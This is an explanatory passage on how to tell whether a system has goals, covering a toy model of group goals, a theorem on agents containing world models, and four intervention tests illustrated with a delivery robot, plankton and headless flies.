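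A toy model shows why individual goals don't simply add up to a group goal. In this model, a choice reveals a goal if some combination of beliefs and values would make it strictly better than every alternative. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a fair coin, and both toss. Each player's choice can reveal a goal. For example, a player may want her result to differ from the other player's, and believe that he can foresee and copy a deliberate choice but can't foresee a coin toss. Given those beliefs, choosing heads or tails would always lose, while tossing would win half the time.

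The pair can also be treated as a single agent that selects both players' moves. The two tosses make four results equally likely. Whatever value the pair puts on each result, the average can't be higher than the value of the best one, which the pair could have chosen outright. Tossing is therefore never strictly better than choosing, so the pair reveals no goal, although both members do. If both players had chosen heads, the pair would have revealed a goal, because it might value two heads above every other result.

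The condition is far too easy to meet, because any definite choice is the best one under preferences that favour exactly what happened. By this standard, even a rock could count as having the goal of staying where it is. The model is useful for showing that a whole can lack a goal even when its parts have goals, but it can't be used to identify which wholes have one.

Another approach looks at how a system decides. A system that deliberates generates several possible courses of action, favours some over others, and acts on the result. A system that reacts has only one possibility to consider. Either kind becomes a controller if it repeats the process as conditions change. A thermostat repeats a reaction, while a planner repeats a deliberation and may hand part of the work to other systems.

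In a hierarchy, the goals of different levels can explain different parts of the behaviour. In the advertising example, spending below the owner's cap followed the manager's preferences and would change if they did. At the cap, only the owner's decision could change it. So the manager's goal explains the spending in a branch that needs little advertising, and the owner's goal explains it in a branch that needs a lot.

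### Must an agent be built like one?

Something could logically behave like an agent in every situation without containing anything like goals, beliefs and a way of combining them. For example, a table could list the right action for every possible history of observations. Someone using the table would behave exactly like the agent it was copied from, although the table does no planning.

Such a table would be too large to build. Even with only two possible observations at each step, a task of 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰. Any real system that does as well must be more compact, which suggests that it exploits some structure in the problem. It is harder to tell whether the system must also have the structure of an agent.

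In 2025 Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved part of the answer for agents that can pursue many different goals, including goals that take several steps, in an environment they can fully observe. If such an agent succeeds often enough, its choices contain a model of the environment, in the sense that an observer can use them to work out how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. The recovered model is more accurate when the agent can achieve goals with more steps and fails less often.

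The method is like offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose an action opens a door 70% of the time. The agent gets ten tries and chooses as its goal either opening the door at most k times or opening it more than k times. If k is 6, "at most" succeeds 35% of the time, so a good agent picks "more than". If k is 7, "at most" succeeds 62% of the time, so the agent should switch. From where it switches, we can infer that the true probability is close to 0.7.

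The theorem concerns knowledge of the world, which corresponds to the belief criterion. It doesn't establish that the agent contains a goal, because the person running the test supplies one each time. It also doesn't show where the model is or what form it takes. The theorem excludes agents that pursue only one goal or look just one step ahead, so it doesn't apply to most thermostats, reflexes and wasps.

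Behaviour in ordinary conditions leaves much open about a system's goals, so researchers have to test the system by interfering with it. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes such tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store and stabilise information about goals, in both AI systems and organisms.

### Four tests for a level

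The arguments above suggest four interventions on a particular level of a control hierarchy. The first, from the substitution argument, is to block the usual means. The second, outcome devaluation, is to change what the outcome is worth. The third is to move the target, which distinguishes a system that aims at the target from one that follows a stored route. The fourth is to disconnect the level above, which shows what the lower level can do on its own.

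| Test | If the level adjusts or carries on | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual means | It can reach the outcome in more than one way | It is tied to one means, or knows no other |
| Change the outcome's value | The value of the outcome affects what it does | The value has no effect here, though it may at a higher level |
| Move the target | It responds to the target, or to a cue that moved with it | It is following a stored place or route |
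| Disconnect the level above | It holds what it needs to continue | It needs a target, or readiness, from above |

The three-layer delivery robot is a convenient test case. If a box in the corridor blocks the usual route, the middle layer should steer round it and then head for its coordinates again. The middle layer passes this test, at least with simple obstacles.

Next, the customer cancels the parcel. The middle layer drives on because nothing it receives has changed. The top layer also continues unless someone edits its list, so in this design the parcel's value matters only to the people who write the list. If the customer moves to another office, the robot still goes to the old one, so the middle layer's goal is to reach a place, not a person. Finally, if the link to the top layer fails halfway along the corridor, the middle layer should complete the journey and then have no next destination.

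The middle layer thus has a goal in the behavioural sense, but only for one journey at a time, and it does not help decide whether the journey is worthwhile. The level that keeps the behaviour on course, which can be identified by combining disconnection with an obstacle, is easily confused with the level that would stop pursuing the outcome if it became worthless. These are different levels in the robot, and probably also in a rat pressing a lever.

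Moving the target can also correct a mistaken guess about what the goal is. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of plankton that change their depth over the day. Experiments with lamps show that they respond to light, so their goal appears to be staying at a certain brightness. But the behaviour probably evolved because of a benefit that varies with light, such as safety from predators. If an experimenter moved the light and the predators independently, the plankton should follow the light into danger.

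Each test can also mislead. A level that fails when its usual means is blocked may have the goal but no other way to reach it, so the experimenter should first check that it can perform another suitable action. A level may pass because its surroundings correct its errors, as a wall did for the walker on a line. The experimenter must devalue the outcome while the action is not being performed, or the level may learn from the action's new results.

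Disconnection is the roughest of the four. In Braun and colleagues' headless flies, the neurons that no longer produced walking might have lost a goal held in the brain, or only the other neurons through which they worked. A level that stops after disconnection may have lost its target, its readiness or some routine support. Restoring these one at a time could show which loss stopped it. If a constant signal from above is enough to restart the behaviour, and the behaviour still corrects for disturbances, the upper level was supplying readiness and the target was below it.
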